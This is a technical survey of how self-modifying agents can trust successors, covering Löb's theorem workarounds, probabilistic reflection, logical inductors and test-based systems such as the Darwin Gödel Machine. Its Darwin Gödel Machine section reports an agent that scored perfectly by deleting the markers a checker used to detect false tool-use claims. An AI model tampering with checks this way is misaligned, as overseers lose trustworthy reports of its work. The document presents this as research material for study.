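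That successor sets the registers only after proving Good(x, y) itself, a stricter rule than the parent's. If it used the parent's rule, it might act on Assert(Good(x, y)), or on Assert(Assert(Good(x, y))), and so on. The parent would know only that Good(x, y) holds inside *some* number of nested Asserts, like the AI that didn't know n. If each successor instead had a fixed limit on the number of Asserts, one lower than its parent's, the line of agents would eventually end.

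Weaver's simplest answer is to let the second agent think but not act, so that it remains an assistant. For a self-modifying machine, this might mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

For successors that do act, Weaver adds constants c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on to the theory, with the axioms c₁ = c₂ + 1, c₂ = c₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent acts only after proving that, if it does, its goal will be achieved behind c₁ Asserts. Its successor must prove the same with c₂, the next agent with c₃, and all of them use the same theory. The parent knows that its successor will act only on a proof with c₂ Asserts. Assertible soundness adds one more, which makes c₁, so the parent's own rule permits it to build the successor. (It must also prove that the successor will do something. That may be easy if a slow method of reaching the goal is known and the successor only has to look for a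 faster one.)

Ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of these axioms. For the first three, c₁ to c₄ could be 3, 2, 1 and 0. No ordinary numbers satisfy them all, because c₁ would have to be larger than every number. Weaver suggests thinking of c₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and admits that the system is nonstandard. He assumes, without proof, that the guarantee against false conclusions carries over to the larger theory. He also doubts that the delegation problem, as it stands, has a standard solution.

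### Logics that drop a premise of Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem uses D1, D2, D3 and a self-referential sentence, and it fails if any one of them is missing. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this fact to the modal logics that philosophers and game theorists use to describe rational agents. In these logics, Kφ means the agent knows φ, and Bφ means it believes φ.

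Several popular logics of belief include a version of D3 called *positive introspection*, which means that if an agent believes φ, it also believes that it believes φ. They also assume that the agent does not believe a contradiction (¬B⊥). If the agent can understand self-referential sentences, these assumptions conflict, because by D1 the agent believes in its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for a consistent reasoner. Ahrenbach says such a logic *crashes*. The standard logics of knowledge also crash, because they contain the axiom Kφ → φ, which means that whatever the agent knows is true.

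Ahrenbach keeps self-reference, because people can understand self-referential sentences, and he keeps the truth axiom for knowledge. His two logics give up positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. They also leave out negative introspection, the principle that an agent knows what it doesn't know, because positive introspection would follow from it. In its place, one logic lets an agent believe φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. Ahrenbach thinks it would be overconfident for an agent to believe it knows whatever it believes, and this stronger condition would also bring positive introspection back. His other logic has a weaker condition, under which an agent can believe φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ.

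Löb's theorem no longer follows, but the truth axiom and D1 are enough to produce a contradiction. As with Rosser's predicate, the contradiction comes from a sentence R, here equivalent to "the agent does not know R", and the argument uses neither D2 nor D3. Ahrenbach uses possible-worlds models to show that his logics avoid Löb's theorem, but those models cannot contain a sentence like R. To make the logics safe for the reflective agents he has in mind, he would also have to drop the truth axiom or D1 for knowledge.

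The argument does not apply to belief alone, because the logics do not state that beliefs are true. But without that assumption, a parent cannot infer φ from its successor's belief in φ. If an agent believes what it proves in PA, a designer cannot remove D3 just by choosing another logic, because D3 is a theorem about proofs in PA.

### Arithmetic without guaranteed products

Dan Willard weakens the arithmetic instead. His *self-justifying* systems have an axiom that states their own consistency, and they remain consistent because they cannot prove that multiplication is *total*, meaning that every two numbers have a product. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020) explains that they treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers. A system can confirm that 2, 6 and 12 stand in this relation without proving that every pair of numbers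 has a product. *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) lists a paper on systems that can prove addition total but not multiplication. Other versions cannot prove that either operation is total.

The growth of code numbers suggests why products matter. If a coding scheme uses a fixed number of digits for each symbol, joining two proofs end to end gives a code about as large as the product of their codes. D2 requires the theory to prove that the joined proof exists, which it may be unable to do if it cannot prove that large products exist.

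Small changes to a system can break these exceptions. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that two of them fail if the system assumes that multiplication is total, meaning that any two whole numbers have a product. One is compatible with an idealised version of the rounded floating-point multiplication that computers use. The consistency axiom also covers only certain methods of proof, such as semantic tableaux, which prove a statement by showing that every attempt to make it false leads to a contradiction. According to the 2020 paper, the consistency axiom's meaning changes fundamentally if the system takes every instance of "A or not A" as an axiom instead of proving it as a theorem.

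A parent with such a theory would have the consistency statement that it lacked in the register puzzle. To rule out every bad pair, it would also have to prove that the theory can refute every bad pair. General claims about which proofs exist are hard to prove in arithmetic this weak. The parent would also lack much of the mathematics that engineers use to predict what a machine will do.

### Consistency one derivation at a time

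Artemov's selector proof of consistency does not change PA. Any derivation D in PA uses only finitely many axioms, and for each n, PA can prove that its first n axioms are consistent. Given D, the selector computes an n large enough to cover the axioms D uses, then outputs a PA proof that D does not end in a contradiction.

Artemov argues that Con(PA) is a stronger claim than the consistency of PA. The difference comes from nonstandard models, where "for every number" also covers extra numbers that code no real derivation. *Provability of Consistency* concludes that selector proofs remove a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

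They do not give the parent the general statement it needs before building the successor, which is that no derivation the successor produces will contain a contradiction. PA proves only that each derivation *provably* contains no contradiction, which is Weaver's quantified paradox again. Once the successor has produced a derivation, the parent can apply the selector to it, but it could also just check whether the last line is a contradiction.

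A different rule for acting could use this. In Weaver's system, a statement of the same form lets the system derive that its own consistency is assertible. If a parent's rule accepted selector proofs in place of the general statement, it might even allow a stronger successor, because *Properties of Selector Proofs* shows that PA has selector proofs of the consistency of infinitely many sound theories stronger than PA. As in Fallenstein's sequence, the parent could then rely only on its successor's checkable claims.

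Artemov considers the objection that an inconsistent theory would prove its own consistency anyway. He replies that the proof is first an informal mathematical argument, which would fail if the theory were inconsistent. Formalising it in PA then shows that it uses no assumptions from outside PA. This answer is reasonable for a mathematician, who can judge the informal argument, but a parent that accepts only formal proofs has only the formal version.

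### Does trust require a proof of soundness?

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Morgan Rogers argues that asking for a proof of soundness is a mistake. The symbols of a logic L have no meaning until something connects them to the world, and whether L is sound depends on that connection. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling may follow its rules of inference perfectly and still be wrong about real games. No agent can prove in L that the connection is right, but any agent that acts on conclusions drawn in L already assumes it is. Rogers thinks this assumption should extend to proofs in L from any source. Agent A can then use agent B's proofs without endorsing B's other beliefs or its method of finding the proofs.

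Abram Demski, who has worked on the problem at MIRI, asks in the discussion what such an agent would do differently. If the assumption affects A's decisions, A is really using the larger system L′ and so still cannot trust itself. If it has no effect, A is the same agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described, and their result still applies.

Rogers answers that A's reasoning doesn't change. Both agents accept only proofs in L, and A no longer has to prove that L is sound. Rogers thinks that any definition of trust under which an agent cannot trust itself must be a bad one. Demski defines trusting B as being willing to hand it an important task, and A still has to decide whether to do so. If A may act only on proofs in L, it cannot approve B. Rogers considers it a separate problem to make sure that B acts as its proofs require.

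Rogers also suggests that an agent could test its belief in soundness against experience and revise it when it fails. Demski doubts that this would help much, because an agent cannot check many of the things it reasons about, such as facts that no computation can settle. Demski later conceded that he had been too insistent on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. He noted that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had claimed only that Löb's theorem *seems* to present an obstacle.

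Rogers's proposal works for M and its assistant. When a proof in L arrives, the agent acts on it, much as it would under Weaver's wider licence. To build B before B has proved anything, A needs the split criterion, a rule that lets it act on the fact that B will use only proofs in L. Rogers does not explain how A would decide when to apply this rule, or how A would judge whether a new processor for B was worth $300.

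## Trust between agents that reason with probabilities

The agents discussed so far either accept a sentence or do not. Engineers who install a new processor are content to be nearly certain that it works. Löb's theorem concerns proof, so an agent that claims only to be 99% sure of things might escape it. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities but, as Demski and colleagues point out, he did not show that such an agent would approve successors of its own design.

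Löb's proof fails if we read □φ as "the agent assigns φ a probability of at least 99%". An agent that is 99% sure of φ and 99% sure of φ → ψ may be only 98% sure of ψ, because either premise could be wrong. So D2, which the proof uses twice, fails. Raising the threshold to 100% restores D2 but breaks D1, because an agent cannot always be certain that it has assigned a sentence a probability of exactly 100%.

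### The sentence "you assign me less than 30%"

Let P(φ) be the probability that an agent assigns to the sentence φ. The agent's language has a symbol for P, so the agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. P obeys the usual laws of probability and equals 1 for every theorem of T.

Suppose an agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "the agent assigns G a probability below 30%." If the agent assigns G less than 30%, it is certain that it does, so it is certain of G and assigns it 100%. If it assigns G 30% or more, it is certain of that, so it is certain that G is false and assigns it 0%. Both cases are contradictory.

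In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász showed that a slightly weaker kind of self-knowledge is consistent. Their *reflection principle* applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

The agent knows each of its probabilities to within any open interval, however narrow, but it need not know the exact figure. It still cannot assign G less than 30%, or more than 30%, for the same reasons as before. But it can assign G exactly 30%. The principle then makes it certain that P(G) lies between 29.9% and 30.1%, and certain of any narrower range around 30%, but never certain whether P(G) is below 30%. It gives that a probability of 30%, which is what it gives G, so there is no contradiction. (G is in fact false, since 30% is not less than 30%.)

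D1 fails because of the sentence "you assign me less than 100%". By the same argument, the agent must assign this sentence exactly 100%. If the agent were certain that it had done so, it would be certain that the sentence was false, which contradicts the 100% it assigned.

### A soundness schema for probabilities

The reflection principle implies a statement much like the soundness schema. For every sentence φ and every probability p,

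P(if P(φ) ≥ p, then φ) ≥ p

If the agent assigns φ a probability of at least p, it must assign at least p to anything φ implies, including this conditional. If it assigns φ less than p, the principle makes it certain that it does. It is then certain that the first half of the conditional is false, so it assigns the conditional a probability of 100%.

For any sentence, an agent can therefore be at least 99% sure that if it assigns the sentence a probability of 99% or more, then the sentence is true. An agent that relies on proofs can prove the corresponding statement, that if a sentence is provable then it is true, only for sentences it can already prove. The probabilistic agent assigns 0% to "3 times 5 is 12" and knows that this is below 99%, so the conditional doesn't lead it to believe the sentence.

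In the register puzzle, suppose that the successor shares P with its parent and sets the registers to x and y only if P assigns Good(x, y) a probability of at least 99%. For any particular pair, the parent then assigns a probability of at most 1% to the successor choosing that pair wrongly, which is an expected loss of at most $10. But with a hundred possible pairs, these limits add up to 100%, so they don't limit the probability that the successor will choose some pair wrongly.

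### Why the principle did not produce a tiling agent

Christiano and his co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable P exists, but the theorem does not give a way to calculate it. No program could even approximate P. P gives 100% to every sentence that T proves and 0% to every sentence that T refutes. A program that could tell whether P was above or below one half would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and logicians have shown that no program can do this for a theory like PA. An agent that had P would also know everything T can prove, so it would have no reason to build a successor that finds proofs faster.

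The procrastination paradox also returns, even if each agent must be more certain than the last before it waits. For example, a line of agents might share P and want somebody to press a button. Agent 1 waits if it is at least 50% sure that a later agent will press it. Agent 2 waits only if it is at least 75% sure, agent 3 only if it is at least 87.5% sure, and so on, with the permitted doubt halving each time. An agent that is less sure than its threshold presses the button itself.

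Agent 1 has to judge the sentence "agent 2 or a later agent will press". Agent 2 will press unless P gives at least 75% to a press by agent 3 or later. So the sentence amounts to "if P gives at least 75% to a press by agent 3 or later, then there will be such a press". This is an instance of the schema, so it has a probability of at least 75%. Agent 1 required only 50%, so it waits. Agent 2 is at least 87.5% sure by the same reasoning and waits too, as does every agent after it. Each agent is surer than its rule requires, and nobody ever presses the button. (Fallenstein worked out a version of this argument.)

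### Conclusions that new information can reverse

Probabilities also create a difficulty that proofs do not, because new information can lower a probability as well as raise it. If T proves φ, it still proves φ when axioms are added, so a parent that trusts its successor's theory does not have to consider what else the successor knew.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give the example of a bet on a coin that pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The successor accepts any bet that it values at more than $20, so it accepts this one. (Their draft puts the expected value at $25, but with a fair coin it is $30.) The parent, however, knows that somebody offers this bet only when the coin has already come up tails. The bet is then worth $10, and if it costs $20, the successor loses $10 every time it plays. The parent is therefore right not to rely on the successor, even though the successor reasoned correctly.

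The trouble goes away if the successor knows everything the parent knows. A successor that knew about the tails would value the bet at $10 and refuse it. A parent can even have reason to hand a decision to a successor that will know more. Suppose the bet costs $20 and is open whichever way the coin falls, and the successor will see the coin before deciding. The successor gains $30 after heads and refuses the bet after tails, so it averages $15. A parent that committed to the bet in advance would average $10.

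An ideal reasoner that never forgets can always trust its later self in this way, because its estimate today equals the estimate it expects, on average, to make tomorrow. But an ideal reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, as P does. A real machine learns by calculating as well as by observing, and the usual laws of probability do not describe how its beliefs should change as it calculates.

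### A market in mathematical sentences

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed the *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day as it has more time to compute. One can picture it as a market where a contract on a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true. The contract's price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the inductor's probability for φ that day. The traders are programs that use past prices to decide what to buy and sell. The inductor must set prices so that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

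Suppose the market charges 15 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is 7, whatever n is. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader that sells one contract a day pays out 10 cents on average and makes 5 cents. The inductor must eventually lower its price to about 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits, in which case it must learn that method.

Contracts on sentences about the inductor's own prices trade on the same market. A contract on "the price of this contract today is below 30 cents" ends up priced close to 30 cents, much as in the earlier argument, but here a program computes the prices.

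The inductor also learns to trust its later self. Let f(n) be some day after n. Roughly, the *self-trust theorem* is that

Pₙ(φₙ | P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ≳ p

The vertical bar means "supposing that", and ≳ means that the left side can fall below the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, if the inductor supposes that it will later assign φ more than 90%, it should assign φ about 90% or more now. The exact version replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one, to avoid trouble from sentences like G. The inductor doesn't have to know why its later self will be so confident. The later self also keeps what the inductor has already learned, like the successor that had heard about the tails.

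This is close to what a parent needs, but it holds only in the limit. A trader with limited money at risk can make only a limited profit from a limited number of bad days, so an inductor's prices can be absurd for the first million days without breaking the rule. Demski and colleagues write that its early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that must decide on day 500 whether to replace its proof checker cannot tell from the theorem whether 500 days are enough. The theorem is also about an endless sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, while the decision to install a particular device depends on one sentence, and an inductor can get any one sentence badly wrong on the day of the decision.

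### From trusting a belief to trusting a plan

An agent that trusts its later beliefs also needs a way to trust its later actions. Sam Eisenstat found an early result for an agent that consults an inductor each day to choose between two actions. In the limit, this agent expects its own choices over a fixed number of days to do at least as well as those of any reasonably fast program whose choices don't depend on the agent's prices or surroundings.

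Those restrictions leave out most of what makes successors useful. The agent can write out everything such a program will do, so it predicts its rival in detail, which the Vingean principle rules out. The fixed number of days also matters, because the proof relies on an approximate equality for every possible recent history. With two possible actions a day, there are 1,024 histories over ten days and more than a million over twenty. If the agent looked further ahead over time, the proof could need new equalities faster than the old ones became accurate.

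Eisenstat's agent is also poor at judging actions it never takes, because an inductor learns from results. For example, an agent that has never rewritten its code has no results from which to judge a rewrite.

A researcher writing as Diffractor tried to avoid some of these problems in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*. Each day the agent chooses an action and the program that will make the next choice. The argument extends only one step ahead and depends on four assumptions.

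- The expected utility of "I take an action" equals the expected utility of the action the agent will in fact take.
- The environment is fair, so the agent's taking an action is not itself bad news about where that action leads.
- The agent can work out what any rival program would do next, and so can copy the move without becoming that program.
- The agent trusts its next estimate, even after supposing that it will take some particular action.

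The first assumption looks trivial but can fail. Suppose the agent repeatedly picks heads or tails and loses whenever a perfect predictor has foreseen its choice, so it always loses. If it calculates after each round what the other choice would have earned, it always finds that the other choice would have won. It comes to value heads and tails at 0.5 each, but "I pick one of them" at 0. If it instead judges each choice only by the rounds in which it made that choice, it values all three at 0.

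The third assumption removes one motive for changing programs. In Diffractor's example, the environment rewards a dance that the agent only half remembers. The agent may do better by turning into a rival program that includes all the steps, unless it can find out the next step and do it itself.

Under these assumptions, an agent that maximises expected utility keeps choosing successors that do the same. But the proof requires exact equalities, and an inductor satisfies them only approximately and only in the limit. The proof also fails if the agent sometimes tries actions at random, because its successor might then not take the best action. Without random trials, though, the agent's estimates for actions it never takes become unreliable. In the comments, a reader called the fourth assumption unreasonable, and Diffractor became less confident that it holds in general. The post also leaves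 open how such an agent would deal with the procrastination paradox.

### Choosing as if before the facts

An agent that maximises expected utility can want to rewrite itself for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Demski and colleagues use a puzzle in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, so it refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10), so the agent would rewrite itself in advance to follow that policy if it could.

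*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by making the agent choose as it would have wanted to before it saw anything. For each observation o, it picks the action a with the highest value of

E(u | π(o) = a)

Here u is utility, E is the expected value under the agent's original beliefs, and π is the agent's policy, so the condition means "I respond to o with a". The agent in the puzzle pays the $10.

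Dai later proposed a version that chooses the whole policy at once, and Demski and colleagues give a short proof that it never strictly prefers to modify itself. If only behaviour matters, a policy that includes self-modification does no better than one that produces the same behaviour without it. They find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has settled every future response in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. The version that chooses one response at a time is more realistic, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press either a green or a red button, twice, without remembering the first press. It gets $10 if both presses are green, $5 if both are red and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two-thirds sure that its other press is red, it presses red.

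The main theorem concerns this more realistic version. A self-modifying action forces the agent to respond to some other observation in a certain way. For example, a robot might solder its circuits in the morning so that it has to turn right in the afternoon. The theorem has five assumptions.

- *Limited self-modification.* Each modification changes the response to one other observation and cannot force a further modification.
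- *Fairness.* Soldering the circuits is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder them and then turning right anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax.* The robot expects its afternoon choice, whatever it turns out to be, to be worth at least as much as the best combination of morning and afternoon actions allows.
- *Action coordination.* The afternoon choice that looks best by itself is also the best one in combination with a good morning choice.
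- *Knowledge of the decision procedure.* The robot is certain that it will choose by maximising expected utility, though it need not know what it will choose.

*If all five hold, no self-modifying action has a higher expected utility than the best action that modifies nothing.*

Suppose that turning left is worth 6 and turning right is worth 9, and that the morning's work makes no difference. By fairness, soldering the circuits for a right turn is worth 9. The robot knows that if it leaves its circuits alone, it will choose the better turn in the afternoon. It expects that choice to be worth 9 too, so it gains nothing by soldering.

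This result depends mainly on the robot's faith in its own later choice. If it was sure that turning right was worth 9 but expected its afternoon choice to bring only 8, it would modify itself to turn right. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They present the results as sketches. The theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change itself, so it might still do so when the two options are exactly equal.

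Combining this decision rule with a logical inductor is hard because the rule relies on the agent's original beliefs, and an inductor's original beliefs are close to arbitrary. The agent would also need a probability for each set of beliefs it might later hold, but a sentence that lists all its later prices is far longer than any sentence it is pricing now. Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can handle such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this inductor, with some further conditions, will give a more realistic theorem.

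### Learning to expect good choices

A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the strongest of the five assumptions by allowing the agent to underestimate the value of its later choice by up to some amount ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, so the error does not grow, and no modification looks better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. For the robot that expected 8 instead of 9, ε is 1. Errors about coordination and the decision procedure add to this bound in the same way.

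The manuscript puts the agent in a repeated situation so that ε can shrink. The agent considers hypotheses that each pair a combination of actions with a predicted reward, and it records whether the actions earn that reward. Under suitable conditions, the agent's average error over all rounds so far tends to zero.

An agent's average error can tend to zero while large errors keep recurring. An agent that is wrong by 1 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and right in all the others, makes only seven errors in its first million rounds. But it will be wrong by 1 again in round 10,000,000. If it can permanently rewrite its proof checker in that round, its low average error gives little reason to trust the rewrite.

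The manuscript also needs some condition on how the agent's two choices relate to each other. The following table gives the value of each of two morning actions when followed by each of two afternoon actions.

| | Afternoon action 1 | Afternoon action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Morning action A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Morning action B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

A is better than B in both columns. But if the agent believes that it will follow A with action 2 and B with action 1, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8 and chooses B. One remedy is to assume that the agent believes the choices are independent, which may not be true. Another is for the agent to commit to trying every combination infinitely often, though less and less frequently, so that it learns what each one is worth. Under the fairness assumption, it can learn the value of soldering its circuits by pretending to solder them and turning right, so it never has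 to test an irreversible change. An agent that decides only once cannot use the second remedy.

Each modification in these results still changes a single response, and the agent keeps using the same inductor. The manuscript leaves open what happens when a successor has its own inductor with different prices, which is the usual case when one machine builds another.

### Small errors in the hardware

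The bound in Demski and colleagues' theorem allows for an error of ε, but it does not cover a processor that sometimes goes wrong. Their model leaves out hardware, on condition that it runs the software faithfully, and treats every self-modification as certain to work. The theorem would not cover even a reliable new processor, because a modification in the model changes only one of an agent's responses, and a processor carries out all of them. Simple arithmetic that does not depend on the theorem still suggests how far approximate trust could extend.

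If utility is measured from 0 to 1 and h is the probability that a hardware error ever changes what the successor does, such errors can lower expected utility by at most h, however bad their consequences. In the register puzzle, the worst error turns a gain of $20 into a loss of $1,000. A one-in-a-million chance of that error lowers the parent's expected winnings by about a tenth of a cent. A parent that had to prove W(x, y) → Good(x, y) could not build the successor, because no proof can rule out an event that might happen.

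So an expected-utility agent can tolerate rare errors and weigh them against other things, such as the price of a better processor. It needs to consider the total risk over the whole line of successors. If each replacement has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the next agent's code, the chance of at least one corruption in a million replacements is about 63%. The total stays small if reliability improves quickly enough. For example, if each successor halves the error rate of the one before, the probabilities add up to no more than twice the first one, even in an endless line. An agent might achieve this by running more copies of each calculation and taking a majority vote.

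Voting works only if the copies fail independently. A design fault that makes a processor get certain multiplications wrong will affect every copy. The parent may be using the same design to calculate the error rate h, in which case the fault will make its estimate wrong too. The self-trust theorem doesn't help, because it describes an inductor whose program runs exactly as written. The parent needs evidence about h from outside its own calculations, which in practice usually means testing the hardware.

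## Accepting changes on tests instead of proofs

An agent that tests a new processor before installing it has evidence that the processor works, but no proof. Recent self-modifying programs also rely on tests to judge changes to their software. Löb's theorem does not stop them, because they don't try to prove that their successors are sound. But a harmful change can pass its tests, and the risk adds up over many changes.

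### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but dropped the proof, because they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes help. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that passes tasks to a large language model and carries out the model's replies. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. An archive holds this agent and, later, its descendants. Each round has four steps.

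1. **Selection.** The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Self-edit.** The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The edited version is the child.
3. **Testing.** The child attempts ten programming tasks from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents may go on to a total of 200. (The numbers differ slightly between benchmarks.)
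4. **Archiving.** If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is better than waiting, because the rewrite may replace the only version it has. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its old versions, so it can try a change that looks bad and still return to an earlier version. Two ancestors of its best agent on one benchmark scored lower than their parents.

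The language model, the benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive never change. The agents change only how they use the model. For example, one learned to replace a piece of text instead of a whole file, and another learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

### What the scores measure

Zhang, Hu and their co-authors used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on 50 Polyglot tasks.

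On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as before, but the best agent's score fell to 30.7%. Such drops are common after picking the highest of many noisy scores, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability. The system had also used those 50 tasks to develop the agent.

Part of the improvement carries over to other tests. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 19%. The agent developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the first agent's 20%.

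SWE-bench Verified has since proved to be a poor measure, even though people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which lowers scores. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which raises scores. The first and best agents used the same model, so this exposure alone is unlikely to explain the gain. However, a score of 50% does not mean that the agent would fix half of all new bugs.

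An agent can also raise its score by interfering with the test. In a side experiment, the system tried to stop the language model from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking code used to detect such claims. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of malicious behaviour in the agents, which they ran in isolated environments with time limits. But they warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-modification could make an agent less safe with each generation.

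### Later systems

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several other systems that can edit more of their own machinery or that choose changes differently. Gödel Agent alters its own code while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent builds and changes its tools during a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how productive all of an agent's descendants will be, which is closer to Schmidhuber's target theorem than the agent's own score is. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), both Gödel Agent and the more recent Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

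The Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents, but in separate periods so that the standard for judging the agents doesn't change too quickly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that practical systems have all replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with some statistical estimate.

### What a passed test supports

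Suppose the parent in the register puzzle tests its successor on 1,000 similar puzzles, and the successor never chooses a wrong pair. If the puzzles are a fair sample of those to come, the parent can be 95% confident that the successor's error rate is below 0.3%. At that rate, the possible $1,000 loss reduces the expected winnings by about $3, so building the successor is a good bet. The parent can conclude this without proving that T is sound or even knowing how the successor works.

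The test supports a claim only about puzzles of that kind, not about whether the successor will judge its own successor correctly, which the test didn't cover. The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent with a higher coding score is better at modifying itself. This is plausible, since self-modification is a coding task, but writing a change is different from knowing whether it is good. The system uses benchmark scores to evaluate changes, so no agent has to decide whether another can be trusted.

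No automatic test can be right about every possible change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a gate, meaning any program that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. For simplicity, a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad otherwise. The current program outputs 0. The proposed replacement contains the gate's code and can reconstruct its own code. It runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a change that is no improvement or rejects one that is. A gate that makes random choices also cannot have at least a two-thirds chance of being right on every change.

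The result still allows a gate that never accepts a bad change, as long as it rejects some good ones. A Gödel machine with true axioms works this way. A test avoids the problem differently, by measuring performance on a fixed set of tasks for a limited time, which a program can always do. But the limited score may differ from the true one. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that each raise the limited score and lower the true one. For example, each new version of a program might run slightly faster in a one-hour test but crash a little sooner on its second day of use.

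### How small risks add up

Bad changes accumulate over a long line of successors, as hardware errors do. If each accepted change independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad change is about 63% after 1,000 changes and more than 99% after 5,000.

The total stays bounded if the allowance for error shrinks with each change. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test of whether the new version scores higher on average than the current one. If δ is the total risk that the designers will accept, the kth test may have a probability of at most

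αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

of accepting a change that is not an improvement. With δ = 5%, the first test has an allowance of 2.5%, the second about 0.83% and the third about 0.42%. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the sum of all the allowances, even over an endless series, is exactly δ. The chance of ever accepting a change that fails to improve the score is therefore at most 5%. The tests need not be independent of one another, because the chance that at least one goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

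A smaller allowance requires more evidence. Let μ be the true gain in the average score, measured from 0 to 1, and let β be the acceptable chance of missing it. For one simple test, the following number of comparisons is enough:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

The table shows the approximate numbers for δ = 5% and a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement.

| Test | Allowance for error | Comparisons for a gain of 2 points | Comparisons for a gain of 1 point |
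|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 59,000 | 236,000 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 92,000 | 368,000 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 158,000 | 631,000 |
| 1,000,000th | 0.000000000005% | 249,000 | 994,000 |

Although the allowance for error shrinks with each test, the millionth test needs only about four times as many comparisons as the first. The size of the gain affects test length more. Halving the gain makes the test four times as long, and gains tend to get smaller as a system improves.

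The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluated each agent on at most 200 tasks. With 200 tasks, this test would accept the first change only if it raised the measured score by more than 19 percentage points, and the 1,000th only if it raised the score by more than 41 points. More efficient tests can lower these figures, but small improvements will still need a lot of evidence.

### What the stricter tests cost

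Wu and colleagues compared several rules in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds each, in which a system adjusted a program for calculating integrals. When the system accepted any change that did better on eight sample problems, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the shrinking allowance, no run did, and the share of problems solved at the end was slightly higher, at 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but the system needed almost nine times as many comparisons. A constant allowance of 5% per test also produced no errors in these runs and needed fewer comparisons than the shrinking one.

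In another set of simulations, between 3% and 4% of runs with the constant allowance accepted a change that was not an improvement, compared with 0.2% or less with the shrinking allowance. Nearly all the errors that the shrinking allowance prevented were changes that made no difference. The system also accepted fewer useful changes with the shrinking allowance, so it ended up with a lower score than with the constant one.

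Wu's team also let a system update an image classifier. The first proposed change raised the classifier's accuracy by about 12 percentage points in 25,000 fresh comparisons, and the system accepted it. The second had raised accuracy by 0.4 points during development, but the gain disappeared in fresh comparisons, so the system rejected the change.

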